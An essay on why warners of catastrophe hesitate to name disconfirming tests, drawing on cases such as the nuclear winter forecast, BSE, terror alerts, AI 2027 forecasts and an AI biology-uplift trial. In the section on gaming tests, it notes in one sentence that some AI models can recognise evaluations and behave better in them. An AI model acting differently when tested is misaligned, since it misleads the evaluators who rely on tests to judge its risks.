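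In one version of the game, each urn held eight blue cores and two orange ones. If a forecaster sees an orange shell, the core is still probably blue, because four of the seven orange-shelled balls in the two urns have blue cores. If the evaluator believes the report, a mismatch between report and core proves that the shell was worthless, so the forecaster does better by claiming to have seen blue. In another version, each urn held six blue cores and four orange ones. Only three of the nine orange-shelled balls have blue cores in that version, so the forecaster does better by telling the truth.

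People misreported 63% of the time in the version that rewarded misreporting and 51% of the time in the other. The difference is in the expected direction but is only 12 points. In the second version, an evaluator who trusted them would have rewarded the truth, so calculation can't fully explain why they misreported. Nunnari says the evaluators also mattered, and that experts are more truthful when their reputation depends closely on whether they turn out to be right.

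This is compatible with Backus and Little's conclusion that checking predictions doesn't help, because the two studies are about different kinds of dishonesty. Checking gives experts a reason to report what they have seen, but not to admit when they have seen nothing.

Catastrophes are rare, so the safest forecast in almost any year is that there won't be one. Fear of being wrong probably keeps some people who see a single worrying sign in a generally calm world from giving a warning at all. It also discourages people who have already given a warning from making smaller predictions that would let others check it, because those predictions will often fail too.

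### A falsifiable claim that risks nothing

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008; final version published 2011) proves that requiring every self-described expert to make a claim that could be proved wrong, and punishing those whose claims fail, doesn't separate real experts from impostors.

Their simplest example has a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. Alice will draw one ball from an urn that may contain balls of n colours. Bob may have looked inside the urn, or he may only be pretending that he has. Following Popper, Alice asks him to name a colour that she will not draw. She pays him an amount u for naming one, and he pays a fine d if that colour comes up. If he refuses, he gets nothing.

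Take five colours and a fine of 100. If Bob has seen the urn, he names the rarest colour. The worst case for him is an urn in which all five are equally common, because even the rarest then has a one in five chance of coming up and his expected fine is 20. If Alice wants informed experts to accept whatever they have seen, she has to pay at least 20. In general she needs:

u ≥ d / n

Now suppose that Bob hasn't looked. Olszewski and Sandroni assume he is extremely timid and judges every plan by the worst urn he could face. By that standard he can't name red, because the urn might contain only red balls and he would lose 80. But he can write the five colours on slips of paper and pick one at random. Whatever the urn contains, Alice's ball has a one in five chance of matching his slip. His expected fine is 20, the same as the payment, so he expects to break even in the worst case. If Alice pays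 more than the minimum, he expects a profit.

A heavier fine doesn't help Alice, because she also has to raise the payment to keep the informed experts. Making Bob rule out several colours doesn't help either.

More data makes it easier for Bob to bluff. If Alice goes on drawing balls and putting them back, he can rule out one sequence of ten colours, picked at random. His claim is falsifiable, but it is almost certain to survive because there are nearly ten million such sequences. If Alice demands that he always rule out something further, however long she has been drawing, he can rule out longer and longer sequences and keep his total risk as small as he likes. This is why even an enormous fine and a tiny payment don't deter him.

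Olszewski and Sandroni also design a contract that keeps impostors out. It fines a supposed expert when his theory does badly on a special test, which a theory can fail even if the data don't contradict it outright. Their result is therefore about falsifiability on its own, and they don't conclude that testing experts is hopeless.

A warner's disconfirmation criterion can be as safe as Bob's slip of paper. Someone who promises to worry less about AI if every AI company closes by Christmas has named an observation that really would lower the risk, but risks nothing by naming it. With five colours, an impostor's claim survives the test 80% of the time, while the claim of an expert who has seen that one colour is missing survives 100% of the time. Surviving therefore favours the expert by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. To judge a test, one has to ask how likely the claim would be to fail if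 the person making it knew nothing, as well as whether it could fail at all.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that real experts can do research. In their example, there are two possible outcomes, and Bob must name the one that won't happen. Alice pays him 250, and he is fined 600 if he is wrong. If Bob thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and can't find out more, his expected fine is 300, which is also the minimum payment under the formula above. He would lose 50 on average, so he turns the offer down.

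An expert can pay 50 to study the question and will then be right three times in four. The expected fine falls to 150, which leaves a profit of 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. An expert who already thinks one outcome at least twice as likely as the other doesn't need to study, because the expected fine is at most 200 and the profit at least 50. Both kinds of expert therefore accept the offer, which the impostor refuses.

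The reply depends on ignorant people being timid, but many people who are badly wrong about the future are very sure of themselves. Someone who feels 90% sure of the outcome without having studied anything would expect a fine of only 60 and a profit of 190, and would happily sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang accept that if Alice doesn't know what ignorant people believe, no contract will attract every expert and keep out every impostor, although some will keep out most impostors.

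If nobody can learn in time whether a catastrophe is coming, a punishment for being wrong that is harsh enough to deter impostors will also deter careful warners. A warner who names no test may then be an impostor avoiding exposure or an expert who has studied the question and knows how little anyone can learn about it.

### Pundits who are never pinned down

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that high-status pundits have learned to appear to make risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid disaster or triumph but leave out when it will happen, how likely it is and under what conditions. Tetlock thinks a rational pundit would do this in a world full of surprises.

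In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, published in Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner imagine a famous columnist invited to a fair contest against rivals, readers and simple rules such as "things will go on as before". A bad result would hurt the columnist's reputation, and even a fairly good one might, because the columnist would probably do little better than the readers and somewhat worse than the simple rules. Only a performance as brilliant as the fans expect would leave the columnist no worse off. Almost nobody is that good, so it makes sense for the columnist to decline.

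This is an argument about incentives more than a measurement of them, but one detail of Tetlock's research supports it. The experts in his long study of political forecasting agreed to give clear answers that he could score, but according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, they knew that their answers and scores would be anonymous.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reviewed old forecasts covering ten years or more to learn how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. Some were clear enough to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was somewhat too high. Others were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Hardly any of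 the forecasters said how confident they were.

The review also found that even the best-known of these exercises had apparently never had their forecasts checked by the people who ran or paid for them, so the forecasters had little reason to fear being tested. It attributes their imprecision to the skill and work needed to turn a rough expectation into a precise forecast. Open Philanthropy's own staff write many imprecise forecasts about their grants, because the things that matter most are impossible to define exactly or would take too much work to define. Fear of exposure fits famous pundits better than it fits people writing long reports for a small audience, though someone who warns of a catastrophe may be in both positions.

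### Smoke over Kuwait

Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster, accepted a test that his warning could fail. In 1983, he and four other scientists published the best-known calculations of "nuclear winter". They argued that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the war. Nobody could test this directly. In January 1991, Iraq threatened to set fire to the oil wells of occupied Kuwait, and Sagan warned publicly that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated him on American television, expected the smoke to stay low and rain to remove it within days.

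Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, and it took until November to put them all out. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke measured the smoke from aircraft that spring and published their results in *Science* in 1992. Over parts of the Gulf, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation. But they judged its effects on the rest of the world probably insignificant, and South Asia still got its harvest. The fires produced fewer particles than scientists had expected, and the smoke was less black, didn't rise very high and didn't stay in the air for long.

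Sagan's forecast about burning oil was specific about place and time, and it failed within the year. People who doubted nuclear winter have brought it up ever since. In a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology, the novelist Michael Crichton used it in his case against nuclear winter, then extended his attack to the science of global warming.

Some of that was fair. The Kuwait oil fires did test one step in the theory, that a large quantity of dark smoke would reach the stratosphere. If the smoke had reached it, that would have supported nuclear winter, so by Yudkowsky's rule the failure had to count against the theory. But the evidence was weak, because a burning city would send up far more heat and smoke in one place than hundreds of separate oil fires. Later evidence on the same step was more favourable to Sagan. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada climbed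 from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun heated the soot in it, according to a 2019 paper in *Science* by Pengfei Yu and colleagues.

Sagan could have protected himself better without being vaguer. He could have given a probability that the smoke would reach the stratosphere, and said beforehand how much people could learn about nuclear war if the forecast failed. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), he listed the forecast among his mistakes and wrote that he hadn't stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were.

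### A scenario with a year in its title

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. He had meant to continue it up to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he put it when he and his colleagues announced *AI 2027*.

The part he did publish helped his reputation. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that it could pass for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. Working there limited what he could say in public, which is another reason a forecaster may go quiet. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

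Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a date for the end of the world. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. They could think 2027 more likely than any other year and still think AGI would probably arrive after it, because their forecast spread the remaining probability over many later years.

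They also filled the story with details they didn't expect to come true. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they had made themselves choose particular goals for the AIs in the story. They gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, since any one guess about something so hard to predict is unlikely to be right.

The forecasts then moved away from 2027 and later back towards it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each author's median for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row below adds the change of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

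| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Events explain only part of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group attributed the change more to improvements in the model than to new evidence. It now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before coding was fully automated. By April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and it moved its dates earlier. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress as much as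 *AI 2027* had projected for five months later.

The press covered the delay more than the reasons for it. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that AI would probably be coding by itself in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The Independent also reported the revision and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

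The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The complaint is right about Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI had moved by two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. It is less convincing about the group's model. With settings at their median values, the old version predicted an AI that could outdo human coders in 2027 to 2028, and the new version predicted one in 2032. The group can also expect people to hold it to the year it put in its title, and it admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

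When the dates were brought forward in November, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change, but put the chance of an AI that could replace human AI researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought past failed predictions mattered less than what would happen next.

Wennerberg, an outsider who took no position on whether the warnings were true, thought that anyone who really believed in such a risk would be beside themselves, yet researchers were making charts about it. He found it easier to believe the activists with placards saying that AI will kill us all, at least in the sense that nobody could doubt their sincerity. If many people feel the same way, a warner who gives careful numbers can lose credibility even if every number is correct.

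Being specific did give the authors a new way to forecast. Because the scenario contained numbers, they could measure how fast the world was moving through it, which they could not have done with a vaguer story. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. At 75%, AI able to do all of a company's coding would arrive in mid-2027.

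It also gave their critics more errors to find. One of the graphs they had shared contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that one measure of coding ability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. In August the authors acknowledged that other predictions had been wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell that hadn't happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey, though they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

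Unlike earlier updates, the August update also made clear that the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. This is reasonable for people campaigning for a slowdown, since they shouldn't have to count a success as a forecasting error. But Gardner and Tetlock describe in Cato Unbound how experts excuse failed forecasts by saying that such a condition was never quite met. The forecasters could reduce that problem by saying now how much delay a given slowdown should cause.

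### Is the fear exaggerated?

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to consider a hypothetical case close to a failed test, in which other researchers repeated a study and did not get the original result. The scientists overestimated how much this would damage the original author's reputation. They also thought better of an author who then admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

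So experts may be keeping quiet to avoid a punishment that is milder than they imagine. Some people have publicly admitted their errors and carried on. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and gave figures for what AI should be able to do by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that those figures were too low, that most other forecasters had made the same mistake, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. But an error that nearly everybody shares is easier to admit than one that opponents have mocked for years.

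The scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study were also judging an imaginary colleague. They knew that results often fail to replicate and had no stake in the outcome. A warner faces not only colleagues but also companies, officials and political opponents who would like the warning to be false, and members of the public who hear only that a prediction failed. Colleagues are more likely than these other audiences to know what the test covered and how confident the warner was.

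Sagan's case suggests that the two audiences do differ. He plainly admitted in a popular book that his Kuwait forecast had been wrong, but eight years later Crichton was still using the forecast to argue against nuclear winter.

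## Could a reassuring result bring safeguards down too early?

People damaged Sagan's reputation by reading too much into the Kuwait forecast, but the same kind of mistake can also hurt the public. When a test comes out well, people may relax about dangers it didn't cover and drop precautions they still need. Someone who warns of catastrophe and fears this has a reason besides embarrassment to avoid saying what would prove them wrong.

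People fear dropping safeguards too early because a test covers a hazard only as it is now, and the hazard may change. A virus can mutate, and a company can replace an AI model with a stronger one. Dropping precautions that are still needed can also be fatal, which is worse than wasting money on unnecessary ones.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost L. If the catastrophe has probability p, going without the precaution has an expected cost of p × L. The precaution is worth having when that is more than C, which means:

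p > C / L

If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the precaution, the threshold for keeping the precaution is 0.1%. In the earlier example, the warner's estimate fell from 30% to 9% when the precursor failed to appear. That is still 90 times the threshold, so the precaution should stay. Reaching 0.1% would take about four results of that strength in total, each independent of the others. If the precaution would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, the threshold rises to 1%, which is still well below 9%.

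So a warner could honestly say both "I am much less worried" and "change nothing." The fear is that the public will hear the first statement and conclude that the precautions can be dropped.

This argument depends entirely on the ratio of L to C, which for AI varies widely from one precaution to another. Stopping a chatbot from giving advice about dangerous viruses costs a developer fairly little. Halting all AI development would cost a great deal, including whatever good the delayed systems would have done. If the halt cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe, its threshold would be 10%, so a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 9% would be a reason to end the halt but keep the chatbot's filter. Some precautions also do harm, as the swine flu vaccinations did in 1976. A warner who says only that "the precautions" must stay hasn't weighed each one separately.

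The threshold explains why someone who warns of catastrophe might keep a precaution after a reassuring result, but it doesn't justify refusing to say what would prove the warning wrong.

### British beef

For years, British ministers and their advisers told the public that beef was safe while a new disease killed cattle by the thousand. Vets had identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in 1986. It destroys the brain, and cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists, led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, how the disease might affect people.

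They had almost no direct evidence, so they reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Scrapie had been in British flocks for more than two hundred years, and nobody seemed to have caught anything from it. If BSE was scrapie that had moved into cattle, it would probably be harmless to people too. The group reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. They added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong, and that a decade or more might pass before anyone could give complete reassurance, because such diseases take long to develop.

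This was close to the argument about C and L, because the probability was low and the possible loss was very large. The government did take precautions, and in November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and several other cattle organs from human food. But ministers and officials quoted the low probability far more often than the warning that came with it.

In May 1990 vets reported a disease similar to BSE in a cat, although scrapie was not known to infect cats. Beef was thought safe mainly because BSE was expected to behave like scrapie, and the cat was a sign that it might not. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded that everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

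On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD in ten young people. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

Scientists in Edinburgh had been watching for a change in the pattern of CJD since 1990. This was a sensible test, but it was slow, because someone infected in the 1980s might not fall ill until the mid-1990s. A few years without unusual cases were therefore only weak evidence that beef was safe, and people had already eaten the meat by the time the result was known.

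A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote. Their campaign of reassurance was meant to prevent an overreaction, but the inquiry judged it a mistake. After March 1996 the public felt betrayed and had less trust in official statements about risk.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions, even though the ban remained in force throughout. The inquiry concluded that people carried out the safety measures less rigorously because many of them did not believe BSE could kill anyone. In 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that others had passed as fit to eat.

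Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, told the inquiry that by "safe" he had meant the risk was negligible, not zero, much as a driver we call safe may still have an accident one day, according to FWi's *Safe beef ‘did not mean zero risk’* (1998). He defined safe as "free from unacceptable risk or harm", which involves one judgement about how large the risk is and another about how much risk people should accept. Shoppers who heard only the word "safe" could not tell that anyone had made the second judgement for them, so they had no chance to disagree with it.

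BSE is good evidence that reassurance can weaken precautions, but much weaker evidence that a warner who names a test will cause this, because the government named no test and relied on an analogy with sheep. Naming one might well have helped. If ministers had said in 1989 that they would reconsider once the disease appeared in a species that did not catch scrapie, they would have found it harder to carry on as before after the cat died.

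### An alert that never came down

The US government had the opposite problem with its terrorism warnings. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, it introduced a five-level scale of attack risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Reese (2008) reported to Congress in *Homeland Security Advisory System* that almost six years later the level had never been below yellow. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* lists 17 changes over the system's lifetime, none to blue or green.

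The risk may have stayed high for much of that time, but the alert level would have been slow to drop even if the risk had fallen. Officials set the level by asking whether information about a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, and how grave an attack would be. These questions are more helpful for deciding when to raise an alert than for deciding when enough quiet time has passed to lower one.

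A commentator on the website Security Debrief explained more bluntly that a senior official would have to tell the public to relax, and nobody was going to do that. The threshold explains why. An official who leaves the alert at yellow bears almost none of the cost, which falls on police forces, airports and companies, but one who lowers it to blue a week before an attack might never be forgiven. For the official, C is close to zero and L is enormous, so almost any probability of an attack is a reason to leave the alert where it is, whether or not this is good for the country.

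In 2009 a task force led by Fran Townsend and William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, reviewed the system. It found that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts and that the level went up more easily than it came down, according to the findings reproduced by Security Debrief. The members proposed that any raised alert should fall back to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. When a union leader asked how this would work, Webster answered that the burden should be on those who wanted to keep the alert, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). But the members also wanted to drop green and make "guarded" the lowest level, because they thought the country would always have to be on guard.

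The Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded alerts in 2011. Each new alert has what the department calls a "sunset provision", a stated date on which it ends, according to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. Officials can extend an alert, but they have to announce the extension. If they do nothing, the alert lapses, whereas under the old system it stayed up.

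The department then issued no alerts for years. It explained in its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* that no threat had met the required standard, so it added "bulletins", which describe general trends and also expire. But officials can renew a bulletin as routinely as their predecessors left the threat level at yellow. The June 2022 bulletin, due to last until the end of November, was the sixth since January 2021, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022).

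The department can also warn too little. In June 2025, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, it issued a bulletin set to expire after three months. When the two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, the department had issued no alert by the second day, and HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) said the lack of an alert was getting harder to justify. An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a warning should continue, but the decision can still be a bad one.

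### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A safety test of an AI model can go out of date especially quickly, because companies release new models every few months. A common fear is that AI will help people without scientific training make dangerous viruses. Models do very well in written biology exams, but exams don't show whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the lab work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody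 taught the participants how to do the tasks.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. A group of experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so the result should have surprised people who expected a large effect.

The detailed results were less reassuring. The participants with AI did somewhat better at four of the five tasks, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

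So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the researchers' own calculation, it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If AI had no effect, the chance of finding no significant difference was about 95%. These figures give likelihood ratios:

| What AI might have done to the odds of success | Probability of no significant difference | Likelihood ratio against no effect | 30% becomes |
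|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled them | 27% | 0.28 | 11% |
| Doubled them | 64% | 0.67 | 22% |

For the models of summer 2025, the trial was therefore good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

How long the result stays reassuring depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would not help much, and the result might hold for years. This explanation has some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it could show them what to do. But if the beginners failed because of the chatbots' mistakes, the result could be out of date as soon as the next model is released. There is evidence for this too, because the models often got the sequences wrong in the task that required working with DNA, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors. They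 warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, and they want policy to rest on repeated testing.

Progress on software tasks gives a rough idea of the pace. If the length of task AI could handle doubled every 135 days, as Greenblatt estimated in 2025, AI could handle tasks two and a half times as long by the time the trial's results came out in February 2026, and eleven times as long by early December. AI's laboratory skill may have improved much more slowly. Still, anyone who cites the trial as evidence about today's models needs an argument that a lack of manual skill held the beginners back.

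It is possible to put a number on how reassurance wears off. Suppose a good result lowers someone's estimate from 30% to 9%, but each new generation of models has a one in three chance of making the result irrelevant. After three generations, the chance that it still applies is only 30%. If it no longer applies, the estimate goes back to 30%, so the new figure is:

0.30 × 9% + 0.70 × 30% = about 24%

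Most of the reassurance has gone, even though nothing alarming has happened. If the new models were worse than anyone had feared, the estimate should rise above 30%.

### Six months to live

In 2023, a commenter on an internet forum specified what would change their mind about AI doom, as critics ask people who warn about AI to do. If AI became able to write non-trivial papers in mathematics and physics and humanity was still alive six months later, the commenter would put the probability of doom below 1% and conclude that something had been badly wrong with their picture of the world.

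Another reader objected that six months of survival would rule out only the fastest disasters. The first AIs to write research papers might be mediocre and stay that way for more than six months. The odds of a slower disaster versus no disaster would stay the same.

The disagreement comes down to how many of the possible disasters are fast. Take someone who starts at 30% and survives the six months:

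| Share of disasters that would strike within six months | Estimate after six quiet months |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 98% | Just under 1% |

To end up below 1%, this person would have to believe that about 98% of the ways AI could kill everyone would happen within half a year of its first real papers. The commenter argued for something like this. If AI could produce a paper for $50 of computing instead of $10,000 of a graduate student's salary, even mediocre papers would speed up research about 200 times. Decades of progress, including progress on AI safety, would take months, so people would either die quickly or solve the problem.

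That is a lot to expect of cheap papers. Publishing two hundred times as many would not produce two hundred times as much progress, and safety research may depend on experiments that take time no matter who writes them up. If AI did solve the safety problem, the low risk afterwards would not support the commenter's promised conclusion that there had never been much danger.

The promise also had no clear starting date. When somebody pointed to a paper that AI had apparently already written, the commenter replied that it was not about mathematics or physics and that people had helped too much. Another reader complained that "non-trivial" was too vague. The commenter agreed and asked instead for papers that built on one another coherently. *AI 17 The Litany*, the post they were discussing, mentioned that the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be good enough to co-author mathematics papers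 by 2026. AI has since gone well past that. The six months are probably over under the loosest wording of the promise, but may have only just begun under the strictest.

The commenter deserves credit for saying what result would change their mind, and by how much. But the case also shows that a warner can reassure people too early even when everyone understands the test. Someone who took the promise literally might now put the risk below 1% because of a period that provides little evidence about slow disasters. Even then, a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1% would be justified.

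### Making reassurance expire

When a terror alert expires, the country returns to its normal level of caution, but when a safety result like the biology trial's expires, the precautions should come back, or at least nobody should relax them further without a new test. Where a mistake would do a thousand times more harm than the precaution, it is safer to treat an out-of-date result as no result. For AI, it also makes more sense to tie the expiry to an event than to a date. A result could lapse when the company releases a stronger model or gives the old one new tools, even if that happens a week after the test.

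A simpler protection is to name the systems that a criterion covers. A warner could say, "If beginners gain nothing from these models, I will worry less about these models," which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But a warner can also use this limit to avoid being proved wrong. If every good result counts only for the model tested, no result will ever count against a warning about future models.

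The solution is to say in advance how far a result for one generation of models applies to the next. A single trial in which beginners gain nothing may be only weak evidence about the next generation. If beginners still gained nothing in several trials of successive models, while those models' exam scores kept rising, that would be evidence that exam scores exaggerate the danger in general. Someone who expects beginners to benefit soon should be able to say how many more such trials would change their mind.

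A warner can also state belief and policy separately. In January 2004, the US homeland security secretary announced that the conditions behind a recent orange alert had eased and that the level would return to yellow (Ridge, 2004, *National Threat Level Lowered*). But he also told selected cities to keep their extra precautions (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Reduces Threat Level for Terrorist Attack*), an instruction the colour alone could not have conveyed.

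For AI, such a statement might read: "My estimate has fallen from 30% to 9%. I would end a halt on development below 10%, but keep the filters on biology advice until the estimate is below 0.1%." People could then argue about the estimate and the thresholds separately. A critic who thinks a halt does more harm than the warner assumes could say so without denying the risk.

Other people may still repeat only half of the statement. Southwood's group put the low probability and the grave consequences next to each other, but for years officials quoted the probability without the consequences. A condition is harder to lose when it is part of the precaution itself. If a rule keeps the filters in place until a named trial on the current models has a good result, a reassuring headline about last year's models does not remove them.

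## Can a stated test be exploited by those it is meant to judge?

If an AI company must keep its safety filters in place until its models do well in a trial, it has a reason to make them do well. The company might make its models safer, or it might find an easier way to get the same trial result. Gaming a test means satisfying or exploiting its wording without changing the risk it is meant to measure. Opponents of a warning can also game a test by quoting it without its conditions. Some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave better in the test. A warner who expects any of this has a reason to keep the test private.

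### Two numbers that became deadlines

By 2009, global warming seemed to have slowed. The surface had warmed at 0.07°C a decade from 1999 to 2008, compared with 0.18°C a decade from 1979 to 2005, and some critics said this undermined the forecasts. Jeff Knight and eight colleagues answered them in a short box in the *Global Climate* chapter (Thorne, 2009) of *State of the Climate in 2008*, an annual report led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

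Knight's group first removed the effect of El Niño and La Niña, natural swings in the Pacific that make some years warmer and others cooler. The adjusted trend was zero, which made the slowdown look worse. They then examined ten runs of a climate model in which the world warmed by 0.15 to 0.25°C a decade in the long term. In 700 simulated years, they found 17 separate decades about as flat as the real one. But the runs ruled out a zero trend lasting 15 years or more at the 95% level, so the group concluded that it would take 15 years without warming to create a discrepancy with the expected rate. They also predicted that warming would resume within a few years.

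The second number comes from research on a different question, how long a temperature record scientists need to tell human-caused warming from natural variation. Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, using satellite measurements of the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. Over ten years the warming was no larger than the natural variation, but over 32 years it was about four times as large. For periods longer than 17 years, the average observed trend exceeded 95% of the trends that climate models produced without human influence. They therefore concluded that scientists need at least 17 years of data.

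| | 15 years (2009) | 17 years (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Surface temperature, without the effect of El Niño | Satellite temperature of the lower atmosphere |
| Question | How long could warming stop if the expected rate is right? | How long a record does it take to detect human influence? |
| Condition | A trend of zero for at least 15 years | A record of at least 17 years |
| Evidence | Ten runs of one model | Three satellite datasets and about 20 models |
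| What it would count against | A warming rate of about 0.2°C a decade | The idea that natural variation explains the warming |

The 15-year figure was a criterion for disconfirming the rate of warming, while the 17-year figure was a minimum record length. Santer's group never said that 17 years without warming would prove anybody wrong.

Critics used both as deadlines. Net Zero Watch's *No Global Warming For 15 Years*, by the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy, quoted the NOAA report's sentence accurately. But it applied the sentence to temperatures from 1997 to 2011 without removing the effect of El Niño. That period began with one of the strongest El Niños on record. It also replaced "zero trend" with the absence of a "statistically significant trend", which is a much easier condition to meet.

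The hostile blog HotWhopper (2013) reports that in June 2013 Christopher Monckton, a prominent British sceptic, wrote of "Dr. Ben Santer's 17-year test", under which 17 years without warming would mean the models were wrong. That December, in an article reposted as *Warmist Are Still Wrong No Global Warming for 17 years 3 months* (2013), Monckton announced that one satellite dataset had gone that long without warming.

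### What would 17 flat years have shown?

The critics' inference was not absurd. If scientists can usually detect warming after 17 years, a failure to detect it must count against the warming at least a little. Santer's result allows a rough estimate of how much. Suppose the average 17-year trend only just exceeds 95% of natural trends, and natural variation follows the same bell curve whether or not people are warming the planet. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the warming is real should then react very differently to two findings that sound alike:

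| Finding after 17 years | Probability if the warming is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant warming | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 83% |
| No warming at all | 5% | 50% | 0.10 | 47% |

Changing the wording from a "zero" trend to a "not significant" one turned a strong test into a weak one. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2016), in *The "Pause" in Global Warming*, calculated every 15-year trend between 1970 and 2014 in four surface datasets. None was zero or below. But in NASA's dataset, the trend was not significant for the 15 years ending in 1986, 1993, 1994, 1995, 2011 and 2012. Each time, adding later years made it significant. Under the looser test, critics could have claimed in 1986 that global warming had stopped.

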